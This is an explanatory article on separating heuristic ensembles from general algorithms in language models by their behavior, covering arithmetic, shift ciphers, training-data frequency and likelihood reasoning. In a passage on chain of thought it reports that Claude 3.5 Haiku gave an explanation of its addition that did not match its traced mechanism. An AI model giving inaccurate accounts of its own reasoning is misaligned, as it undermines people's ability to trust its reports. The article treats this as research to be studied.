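# Telling heuristics from general algorithms in language models by their behavior

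## What are a heuristic ensemble and a general algorithm?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a number (some models split a long number into several tokens). The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) formally defines the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, multiplied by the probability that the text ends after the last token.

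p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) · p(end | x₁ … xₙ)

This definition doesn't mention arithmetic, but a model that puts most of its probability on "95" after "36 + 59 =" has answered a sum. The model learned its method during training; no programmer wrote it. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts a very large body of text well. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the strategies a model learns this way as inscrutable even to its developers. The training distribution is the mix of texts and problems in the training data, and an out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent from that mix or very rare in it.

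The learned method could be memorization, in which the model stores the answer to each sum it met in training and reproduces it. It could also be a general algorithm, meaning one procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a task, given enough time and memory. The long addition that children learn at school is an example. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a system implements an algorithm only if it fits an open-ended range of inputs to the same template. A procedure for judging whether two symbols are the same has to work for arrows, currency signs and any new pair of symbols. A general algorithm whose steps sometimes go wrong is called a noisy algorithm.

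A heuristic lies between these. It is a narrow rule that helps on inputs that fit its condition and has no bearing on the rest. For example, "If both numbers are even, the answer is even" is true but doesn't determine the answer on its own. In a heuristic ensemble, many such rules together can single out an answer. Each rule adds a little to the score of every candidate it favors, and the candidate with the highest total becomes the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found individual units in the model Llama-3-8B that behave like such rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they call the ensemble a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorization and a robust algorithm.

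### Adding three-digit numbers in two ways

Long addition computes 216 + 416 from right to left. The ones digits give 6 + 6 = 12, so the last digit is 2 and the 1 is carried. The tens digits and the carried 1 give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the hundreds digits give 2 + 4 = 6, so the answer is 632.

Now an invented ensemble with three sorts of rule, whose votes are simply points added to a candidate's score.

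The range rule uses a stored list of rough sums, with an entry for each pair of tens that two three-digit numbers can round to. A final 5 rounds up. If the first number rounds to 220 and the second to 420, the rough sum is 640. Every number within 5 of the rough sum gets two votes, and every number 6 to 10 away gets one.

The last-digit rule is a small table. If the numbers end in 6 and 6, every candidate ending in 2 gets one vote.

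The familiar-pair rule covers combinations that turned up often in training. For example, if 16 + 16 = 32 was one of them, the rule gives two votes to every candidate ending in 32 when both numbers being added end in 16.

The table shows the candidates that matter for this sum, and for the sum next to it, 217 + 416.

| Sum | Candidate | Range | Last digit | Familiar pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
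| 216 + 416 | 632 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 216 + 416 | 642 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 217 + 416 | 633 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 217 + 416 | 643 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The ensemble gets 632 for 216 + 416, the same as long addition. It gets 643 for 217 + 416, which is wrong. Both 217 and 416 round up, so the rough sum of 640 is 7 too high, and 17 + 16 is not a familiar pair that could correct it. Long addition gets the correct answer, 633, by adding 7 + 6 = 13, writing the 3, carrying the 1, and continuing through the remaining columns.

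Whether the first two rules suffice depends only on the last digits. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, the rules get 69 right, leave 10 tied and get 21 wrong. The ensemble still gets some of the sums in the last two groups right because the pair is familiar. It therefore does far better than chance on sums that were never stored, which memorization cannot do, but it fails on some sums that look no harder than the ones it gets right.

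The boundaries between the mechanisms are less clean than the definitions suggest. Pure memorization of the sums of two three-digit numbers needs 810,000 entries, one for each ordered pair. The rule for 16 and 16 covers 81 of those sums. If its condition is narrowed until only one sum fits, the heuristic becomes a memorized answer. Long addition also relies on a memorized table, the 100 sums of single digits. It is general because it applies the same step to each column and passes on the carry, for any number of columns.

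Researchers have also found real rules of limited reach in how models handle carries. A model that writes a sum digit by digit starts at the left, so it writes each digit before those in the columns that might send it a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that the models they studied rely on a heuristic that looks one digit ahead. With two numbers this is usually enough. It fails to settle the carry only when the next column adds up to exactly 9, because then the carry depends on columns further right. With four numbers the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so many more column totals are ambiguous, and the heuristic fails. The sum 77778 + 22222 is about the worst case for two numbers, because every column but the last totals 9 and a single carry runs through them all. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) cites this sum as one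 that a very small network got wrong, though it could otherwise add five-digit numbers.

### Which mechanism, and will the answers stay right?

Discussions of "real reasoning" in language models often treat two questions as one: which mechanism produces a model's answers, and whether the model will still answer correctly on untested inputs.

Whether a system uses a general algorithm is a separate question from how often it answers correctly. Suppose the invented ensemble gets 31 more rules, one for each pair of last digits that still fails, and each rule gives two votes to the number at the correct distance from the rough sum. The ensemble will then add every pair of three-digit numbers correctly without ever carrying. When a task has a fixed boundary, enough heuristics can handle every case, and Nikankin and colleagues accept this for a model that predicts legal moves in a board game. A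 model can also use a general algorithm and still be unreliable. If it performs long addition but gets each column right only 99% of the time, independently of the others, it answers about 97% of three-digit sums correctly and about 60% of fifty-digit ones.

Equal scores don't settle the first question either. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence of zeros and ones was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked in each network for the circuit, the subset of components that carries out the behavior. Here they took it to be the smallest set of units that could carry the running result. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This shows that networks with the same perfect score can differ internally, but it is weaker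 evidence than finding an algorithm in one network and heuristics in another, because circuits of different sizes may still follow the same steps.

The two questions are still connected, most strongly far from the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Their simplest illustration is a small network that learned x² from samples between −1 and 4 and can only approximate the curve with straight segments. Its error within that range is at most 0.27, so testing it there would show little wrong. Outside the range, the network extends its last segment in a straight line while x² curves away.

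The repaired ensemble has the same weakness. Its list of rough sums ends at three digits, so it has no entry for 1,216 + 4,416. The ensemble is complete for adding three-digit numbers but covers only a small part of addition in general. A claim that a model "can add" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

The second question matters more to anyone who relies on a model. An accountant who has a model total invoices has no particular interest in how it carries digits, but the invoices will include sums that no tester tried, and a test score is useful only insofar as it predicts performance on those. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical behavior on a test may compute in radically different ways, and that one may use brittle shortcuts that break when the inputs change. Memorization makes the score a worse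 guide, since even a single copy of the test questions in the training data can inflate it. The accountant needs to know about the mechanism because it affects what the test results show. Success on a few hundred sums is a good reason to expect success on the next one if the model follows a general algorithm, but if it uses a heuristic ensemble, that success is mainly evidence about sums of the same kind.

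### One pass or many written steps

A forward pass runs once through each of the network's fixed number of layers and produces one token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys theory and experiments that link the number of reasoning steps a model can perform within a pass to its number of layers.

A model can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before its answer. The model produces these steps by ordinary next-token prediction, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a request in the prompt to explain the reasoning can be enough to elicit them. Each written token brings another forward pass, and later passes can read the earlier tokens, so the text serves as an external memory.

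One model may therefore contain two ways of adding. Suppose its forward pass works like the invented ensemble, so that when asked for 217 + 416 at once, it gives the wrong answer, 643. If it is asked to write out the columns instead, it needs only 7 + 6, then 1 + 1 + 1, then 2 + 4. It may have memorized all of these sums, and it reaches the correct answer, 633. The written steps together carry out long addition, although no single forward pass does.

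A chain of thought can make a very large difference in accuracy. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave three open models the same questions twice, once with room for a chain of thought and once with room for only a short answer. On 800 arithmetic word problems of two to eight steps, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.1% with short answers and 91.1% with a chain of thought. On multiple-choice science questions, it scored 90.5% either way. These models are small by current standards and none has a hidden reasoning phase, so the size of the gap won't carry over to other models. A short answer can also take more than one forward pass, since each token takes one, but the length limit leaves no room for scratch work.

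The steps a model writes often can't be taken as the mechanism behind its answer. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked afterward how it got 95, the model said it had carried the 1. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, and learned to do them separately. Steps written before the answer can mislead too. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B was told to think step by step about a question whose answer is Canberra. A tool that reads which word the network's internal state favors ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning.

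Long reasoning can include steps that don't contribute to the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a reasoning model's final answer is typically fixed well before the reasoning ends, often in one step, and that cutting the text off there shortened it by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. The steps before that point may well matter, so anyone running a test has to state whether it measures the short answer or the whole process of writing and rereading. Failure on short answers is poor evidence about how a model would do with written reasoning, and success with written reasoning doesn't show that the network could do without it.

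Most of the evidence comes from black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers use them to look for a behavioral signature, a pattern that is more probable under one kind of mechanism than under another. The invented ensemble suggests where to look. It does better on pairs that were common in training, so researchers compare results on common and rare material. Many of its stored rules would be wrong in base 9, whereas long addition would only need to carry at nine. Counterfactual variants, tasks that change the usual convention but keep the reasoning the same, are based on this difference. The ensemble's lists end at three digits, so researchers also test length extrapolation, or success on inputs longer than those seen in training. Its mistakes are informative too, but they can mislead, since answering 643 instead of 633 looks like a carrying error even though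 the ensemble's rules never carry. Where researchers know the heuristics, they can check whether the gaps in them predict the failures. They can also pose logically equivalent queries, differently posed questions whose correct answers determine one another, such as what 217 + 416 equals and what number must be added to 416 to make 633. To find out whether any of these tests can be trusted, researchers use controlled training, in which they know and can vary everything in the data that the model learns from.

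## When does a behavioral test favor one explanation over the other?

Suppose a model adds well in base 10 but badly in base 9. An ensemble of heuristics would explain this, but so would a general algorithm that makes more errors in an unfamiliar notation. The drop in accuracy favors the ensemble only to the extent that it is more likely if the model uses the ensemble than if it uses the algorithm.

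Under the Law of Likelihood, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, a result supports one hypothesis over an incompatible one if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is. The odds of the first hypothesis against the second after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

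odds after = odds before × P(result | heuristic ensemble) / P(result | noisy algorithm)

A drop in accuracy on a changed task is strong evidence for a heuristic ensemble only if a noisy algorithm would rarely produce one. To use invented numbers, suppose the drop has probability 0.9 if the model uses a heuristic ensemble and 0.6 if it uses a noisy algorithm. Seeing a drop then multiplies the odds in favor of the ensemble by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who started at 50% would move to 60%, so the drop is only weak evidence. In a test where the ensemble's probability is still 0.9 but the noisy algorithm's is 0.1, a drop multiplies the odds by 9 and moves the same person from 50% to 90%.

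How strongly a result favors one mechanism over the other depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two. If a particular wrong answer has a probability of 0.009 under one mechanism and 0.001 under the other, seeing it multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 9, even though it was unlikely under both. A single odd mistake can therefore be stronger evidence than a large difference in scores.

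If accuracy does not drop in the first test, the probabilities are 0.1 under the heuristic and 0.4 under the algorithm, which shifts the odds by a factor of 4 toward the algorithm. So with these numbers, a success is more informative than a failure. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a 2023 reply to a defense of language models as theories of language, argues instead that networks exploit unintended shortcuts so readily that a success shows little until someone rules the shortcuts out, whereas a failure counts directly against the model. That is right for a test with an easy shortcut and for a claim that the model never errs, but not for every test, because whether a success or a failure is more informative depends on all four probabilities.

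A test with a ratio of 1, the bottom of the scale, favors neither explanation. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes two software agents that fix a bug. One writes the failing cases into the code by hand and the other repairs the underlying fault, but both pass every test supplied. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish them. A useful test has to include a case where the two agents' code would behave differently, such as one the first agent didn't write in.

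### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody can look up the 0.9, because "the model uses a heuristic ensemble" covers an enormous number of possible ensembles, each with its own predictions. The invented ensemble for three-digit sums, for example, failed on some pairs of last digits, but with 31 more rules it failed on none. Statisticians call a hypothesis that covers many versions composite. Its likelihood is an average over those versions, weighted by how plausible each one is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strict defenders of likelihood ratios refuse to use these averages because the weights are too subjective. Researchers who test language models can rarely avoid such averages, but a ratio of 9 leaves more room for error in the weights than a ratio of 1.5, which slightly different weights could easily reduce to 1.

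Choosing the hypothesis after seeing the result is a worse problem. For any record of right and wrong answers, someone can invent an ensemble that would have produced exactly that record, and its likelihood is then 1. The same is true of a deterministic algorithm with faults placed to match the record. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, objects to the law as an account of evidence. On the same blog, Mayo (2026) argues in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* for a severity requirement, under which data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of exposing the claim as false. Statisticians have long disagreed about likelihood and severity, but both approaches lead to similar advice here. Researchers should write down what each mechanism predicts before they run the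 test, and choose a test that the favored mechanism could fail.

Mayo's example comes from work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues on image recognition. People and networks learned to sort objects into categories that depended on how the parts were arranged, and both did well on new objects. The researchers then kept the same parts but swapped which were above and which were below. People changed their classifications, but the networks did not. The earlier agreement was almost no evidence that the networks used the arrangement, since networks that tracked only the parts would have agreed with people just as often.

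Researchers can also measure some of the probabilities instead of guessing them, by running the test on systems whose mechanism is already known. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends this for methods that examine a model's internals, to find out how often they would detect that a supposed mechanism is absent. The same check works for black-box tests.

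### Why similar results can't simply be multiplied

The ratios from several tests can be multiplied together only if, under each mechanism, the result of one test doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Ten such tests with a ratio of 1.5 each give a combined ratio of about 58, which is a strong case. If the results do affect each other's probabilities, each ratio after the first must use the probabilities that hold once the earlier results are known.

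Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all the changed tasks use a notation that the model may split into awkward tokens. If the model runs a noisy algorithm, there is a 0.6 chance that these tokens disrupt it on every task, and otherwise they don't disrupt it at all. If it uses heuristics, it fails each task independently with probability 0.9. The first drop gives a ratio of 1.5 in favor of heuristics, as before. But a noisy algorithm that failed once is certain to fail again, so the second drop multiplies the ratio by 0.9, lowering it to 1.35. After ten drops out of ten the ratio is about 0.58, slightly in favor of the algorithm, because a model using heuristics would probably have succeeded on at least one task.

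Tests that use different materials can still share a flaw. A base-9 sum, a rearranged alphabet and an invented chess opening seem very different, but a short limit on answer length could spoil all three tests. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that lines of evidence can rest on different materials and assumptions without having the probabilistic independence that an argument from their agreement needs. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, instead counts a further test as adding diversity if it discriminates against a rival explanation that the earlier tests did not rule out. If a model's accuracy drops in base 9, for example, testing a second unusual base adds little. Putting spaces between the digits, so that the tokens are alike in base 9 and base 10, tests whether tokenization caused the drop.

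### What each mechanism predicts

The table shows the pattern each mechanism would produce on its own. "Exact algorithm" here means a general algorithm that carries out every step correctly.

| Test | Memorization | Heuristic ensemble | Noisy algorithm | Exact algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training | High on stored problems, about chance on the rest | Better on common kinds of problem, including new examples of them | Little effect among problems with equally many steps | No effect |
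| Changed task | Fails, or gives the stored answer to the familiar version | Large drop, with many answers that fit the old convention | Some drop if the change adds steps or makes them harder | No drop |
| Longer inputs | Fails beyond the stored problems | Falls where the rules' conditions stop applying | Gradual decline as errors accumulate | No decline |
| Type of error | Answers to other problems, or guesses | The same kind of mistake wherever the same rules mislead | A slip in one step, followed by correct work on the wrong value | None |
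| Equivalent questions | Agree if both answers are in store | Agree where both sets of rules happen to work | Usually agree, less often when there are more steps | Always agree |

Several entries in the table are less certain than they look. "No drop" assumes that the algorithm can change the base it uses, but an algorithm can have the number ten built into its carrying step, so that it adds perfectly in base 10 and fails in base 9. A noisy algorithm may also make fewer errors on digits that were common in training, which would look like an effect of frequency. Both possibilities make a drop more likely under the algorithm explanation and move the ratio toward 1.

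Neighboring columns are often harder to separate than distant ones. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked 115 people and four models whether someone had broken a rule. In some cases the rule's wording and its purpose pointed in opposite directions, as when a guide dog enters a restaurant that bans dogs to keep out noisy pets. Half of the material was already on the web, and the researchers wrote the other half after the models' training data ended. Wording and purpose both affected every model's judgments, on old and new cases. This counts heavily against rote memorization, because a store of published cases has no entries for new ones, although the new cases closely resemble the old (the guide dog became a service dog). The result does little to separate the next two columns, because an ensemble would also pass if one part responded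 to breaking the wording and another to defeating the purpose.

A better test uses a case where the two mechanisms predict opposite results. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW". A reader can decode a shift of 25 by going back 25 places or, more easily, forward one. A noisy algorithm that takes the shorter route should do worst at a shift of 13, which requires the most steps. But 13 is by far the most common shift on the web, where people use it to hide spoilers, so memorization predicts a peak in accuracy there. A shift of 1 would not separate the two explanations, because it is both common and easy.

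GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decoded words written in a shift cipher, using a chain of thought. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew toward 12 and recovered toward 25, as it would with a noisy algorithm that can shift letters forward or backward, but it spiked at 13. GPT-4's accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the decoded word was. No single explanation fits all these results, and Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combined noisy reasoning with memorization and a preference for probable outputs. With common words at a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter in its steps and still ended with the right word in 55 of 100 cases, against 34 of 100 at a shift of 4. Memorization may have let it get from the coded word to the answer despite the faulty steps.

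The law of likelihood compares hypotheses that cannot both be true. If a model may use both heuristics and an algorithm, the comparison has to include that mixture as a separate hypothesis.

### Competence and performance

Saying that a model runs a noisy algorithm excuses some of its failures. Linguists have long excused speakers' errors in a similar way. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate "swim". An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

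*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence for language models without using the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely behavior meets a standard on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily use this distinction to discount a model's successes but hardly ever to discount its failures, and they list three kinds of cause that can hide a competence.

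A model that has a general algorithm may still fail a test because the task makes an extra demand. For example, a model asked which of two sentences is better English may answer badly even though it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds tokenization, context length and output limits to these factors. A model may also fail because it has too little computation, as when it has no room to write out its steps. Finally, a second mechanism may disrupt the competent one. In small networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, a general circuit can already be in place while memorized answers still cause errors on new sums.

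Any of these excuses may be true of a given failure. Researchers can test an excuse by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the failure persists. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea of gravity, but they may just have poor motor control. Psychologists therefore showed them objects floating without support, a test that doesn't involve their hands, and the infants stared longer, as if surprised. Similarly, a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be wrong for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, so the vocal tract no longer explained much of the failure to learn language.

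Tests of networks have also favored each explanation in different cases. One study found that people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf report that when another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Lack of competence better explained why image networks failed to judge whether two shapes were the same. Firestone considers other explanations, but notes that eyesight gives people no advantage on this task and that people and networks choose between the same two labels. Yet on a problem that people grasped from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

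People can also excuse a model's error by citing a limit that the model doesn't have. Time pressure gives people less time to think, but telling a model to hurry doesn't by itself reduce the computation in its forward pass. Nunes and colleagues found that some models ignored such instructions and others changed their answers. The models that changed their answers may have been imitating hurried people, and it would be a mistake to attribute the change to a shortage of computation.

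The claim that a model is competent can't be tested if its defender can blame any failure on a limit named only afterward. This raises the probability of failure under the algorithm until it equals the probability under heuristics. The ratio is then 1, so wrong answers are no longer evidence against the algorithm, but the claim no longer predicts anything either. An accountant who is told that a model can add except when something prevents it still doesn't know whether it will total the next invoice correctly. The claim that a model uses heuristics becomes untestable in the same way if its defender can add a rule for every success.

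Models that had done well on analogies between strings of letters did worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. The critics inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The defenders replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. This is a reasonable defense because it can be tested. If it is right, help with counting should restore the models' performance. The help must be limited to counting, because a tool or prompt that supplied the whole procedure would let a model answer correctly even if it had no such procedure of its own.

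Excusing an error as a slip should require the same evidence whether a person or a model made it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to dismiss human errors as slips while treating a model's errors as proof of incompetence, a double standard that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation".

Sometimes that evidence supports only part of an excuse. On the shift ciphers, GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy with written steps, but it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. So it could do the arithmetic, but perhaps it didn't reliably know each letter's position in the alphabet. When Prabhakar and colleagues used a prompt that listed the positions and had GPT-4 convert letters to numbers and back, accuracy rose, as this excuse predicts. But accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13, which not knowing the letters' positions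 doesn't explain.

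## Does accuracy depend on how common the material was in training?

GPT-4's peak at a shift of 13 is one case of a wider pattern. Language models often do better on material that was common in their training data, even where a correct procedure would treat common and rare material alike. Long addition takes the same steps for 23 + 18 as for 24 + 18, even though people write 24 more often. So if a model does much better with 24 than with 23 when each is added to many different numbers, it probably isn't applying one rule to both. An ensemble of heuristics would produce such a gap, because every sum with a 24 in the training data is a chance to learn another rule that covers 24.

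The inference holds only if the common and rare problems are equally hard for the procedure and the model takes in both kinds of number equally well before the procedure starts.

### Counting numbers in the training data

This test requires the training data, which most companies do not release. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) used three models from EleutherAI, a research group that had released both its models and their training data, 800 gigabytes of text called the Pile. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often two terms appeared within five words of each other, such as 23 and 18, or 23 and the product of the two, 414.

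Razeghi and colleagues then tested the models on eleven tasks. Two were plain addition and multiplication, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Two more used the same problems with "#" in place of the operation, so the model had to infer from examples whether to add or multiply. The other seven converted units of time, such as hours into minutes. For each task, they ranked the terms by frequency and compared accuracy on the most and least frequent ones.

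gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher when the first number was common in training than when it was rare. Ranking problems by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer widened the gap to 89.9 points. On addition problems, the model got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

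More examples in the prompt usually widened the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers. On converting minutes to seconds, going from two examples to sixteen raised accuracy from 25.5% to 58.4% and the gap from 62.5 to 82.7 points. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, the model got 99.6% right and the gap was zero. A rule would give that result, but so would any method that almost never fails, and Razeghi and colleagues accept that a gap of zero wouldn't be enough to show reasoning.

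They also say that they make no causal claim, and they recommend research that intervenes during training. Researchers could, for example, change how often particular numbers appear in the data and measure whether accuracy changes too.

Number size is the most obvious factor other than frequency that could produce a gap. People write small numbers more often than large ones and round numbers more often than their neighbors, and small and round numbers are also easier to multiply. A noisy algorithm would therefore show some gap even if frequency had no effect. Suppose that a two-digit first number takes twice as many steps as a one-digit one, and that every step succeeds independently with the same probability. If the model gets a share x of the short problems right, it gets x² of the long ones right. The difference, x − x², is never more than 25 percentage points, so on these assumptions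 length can't account for a gap of 77.6 points.

That doesn't remove the problem, because multiplying by 1 or 10 takes almost no work, and numbers like these probably make up much of the most frequent tenth. Comparing 23 with 24 is fairer, since both have two digits. GPT-J-6B scored more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23, but this is a single pair that the researchers picked as an illustration.

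The second assumption, that the model takes in all the numbers equally well, is harder to check. A network has to turn the written number 87 into an internal code before adding it, and if that code is imprecise, even a flawless procedure will add the wrong number. Tokenization can interfere before that step. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites work by Singh and Strouse in which a leading model's accuracy at arithmetic depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. The manual treats both tokenization and frequency as influences that a test of arithmetic has to control for.

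In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) could read numbers' values almost without error from the internal representations of a range of open models. The remaining imprecision still explained a large part of the models' mistakes in elementary arithmetic, and correcting the representations reduced those mistakes.

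Evidence about facts, not numbers, suggests that frequency also affects how a model encodes what it has learned. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for cases where one simple linear formula turns a model's internal state for a subject, such as France, into its state for the answer, Paris. The formula tended to work better when subjects and answers had appeared together more often in the training data, a strong correlation (0.82). In GPT-J, such formulas formed consistently once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 2,000 times on average. Numbers that appear millions of times far exceed that level, but arithmetic may need a more exact encoding than naming a capital does.

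GPT-J-6B's gap was 77.6 points in multiplication and only 16.8 in addition with the same numbers, which suggests that it encoded most of the rarer ones well enough to add them. Poor encoding could still explain part of the difference between the two gaps, because multiplication magnifies errors. If the model encodes 87 as 87.3, rounding a sum to the nearest whole number removes the error, but multiplying by 40 increases it to 12. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from poor encoding.

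### Common tasks and probable answers

A better test keeps the steps the same and changes only how familiar the material is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) designed a set of such tests in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, the researchers expected accuracy to depend on the probability of the task (how likely a random piece of text is to illustrate it), the probability of the correct output, and the probability of the input, even on tasks with only one right answer.

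One pair of formulas tests the effect of task probability. Multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so this formula is common on the web. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is no harder but has no use. Given the number 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 for the first formula but answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the second.

For the other two probabilities, McCoy and colleagues made three sets of sentences. The most probable set was 100 sentences from a news site. For the second set, they replaced some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length in letters and tokens. They then shuffled the words within each of those sentences to make the least probable set, which includes "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

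| Probability that varies | Task | Accuracy when high | Accuracy when low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin, in its usual form or a rare one | 42% | 23% |
| Output | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

Tokenization is a less likely explanation here than in arithmetic. The researchers matched the replacement words and also asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that it reads as single tokens, and it spelled 99.9% correctly. Prabhakar and colleagues also found a large effect of output probability in their cipher experiments, which used only seven-letter words that split into two tokens. The effects aren't limited to GPT-4, since *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the 2023 work, reports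 them in five models from four companies.

These results don't show that the models were incapable of the rare versions. McCoy and colleagues claim only that one condition is harder than another, and asking for the answer directly in both was enough to test that.

The effect of output probability is the largest in the table, but it is weaker evidence for heuristics than it looks. McCoy and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule:

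P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

Suppose a model has decoded a word letter by letter, with some uncertainty, and the letters favor "stave" over "stage" by 40 to 1. If "stage" is 100 times as common in text, the overall odds are 2.5 to 1 for "stage", and the model will wrongly write "stage". A person reading smudged handwriting reasonably does the same, because most smudged words are common ones. If the model were certain of the letters, the word's frequency would make no difference. An effect of frequency therefore rules out an exact algorithm, but a noisy algorithm followed by a sensible guess would show the effect just as an ensemble of heuristics would. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is therefore fairly close to 1.

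This account also implies that models should rely more on expectations when the evidence is harder to read, and recent models behave that way. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models that write code to match an image. The harder it was to see a small departure from a repeated pattern, the more often the models left it out and continued the pattern. A version of ChatGPT did this 93.2% of the time when it answered without reasoning and 40.8% of the time when it wrote around 64 tokens of reasoning. The model itself determined how much it reasoned, so this is only a correlation. The expectation also came from the image rather than from training, but the trade-off between evidence and expectation is the same.

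A preference for probable text doesn't help a model encode a message, because the correct answer is gibberish whatever the input. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on encoding and decoding 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of random strings. The table shows accuracy at three shifts. A shift of 3 is the best known of them, because Julius Caesar is said to have used it.

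| Task | Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | Random strings | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Decoding | English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Random strings | 28% | 40% | 32% |

If a shift of 6 takes twice as many steps as a shift of 3, a noisy algorithm that encodes 64% of texts at a shift of 3 should encode about 0.64², or 41%, at a shift of 6. GPT-4o encoded none of 25. The likeliest explanation is Musawi and Lu's, that GPT-4o had memorized the coded forms of particular English words. A stored table of letter pairs for a shift of 3 would also explain the drop, but it would work on random strings too, and GPT-4o encoded only 4% of those. That 4% is weaker evidence than the drop to zero, which happened on the same words, because random strings may split into more awkward tokens. When decoding, GPT-4o wrote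 out its steps and had some success in every condition. The famous shift of 3 then gave no advantage on random strings, as one would expect of a noisy procedure with nothing memorized to help it.

### Models that reason before answering

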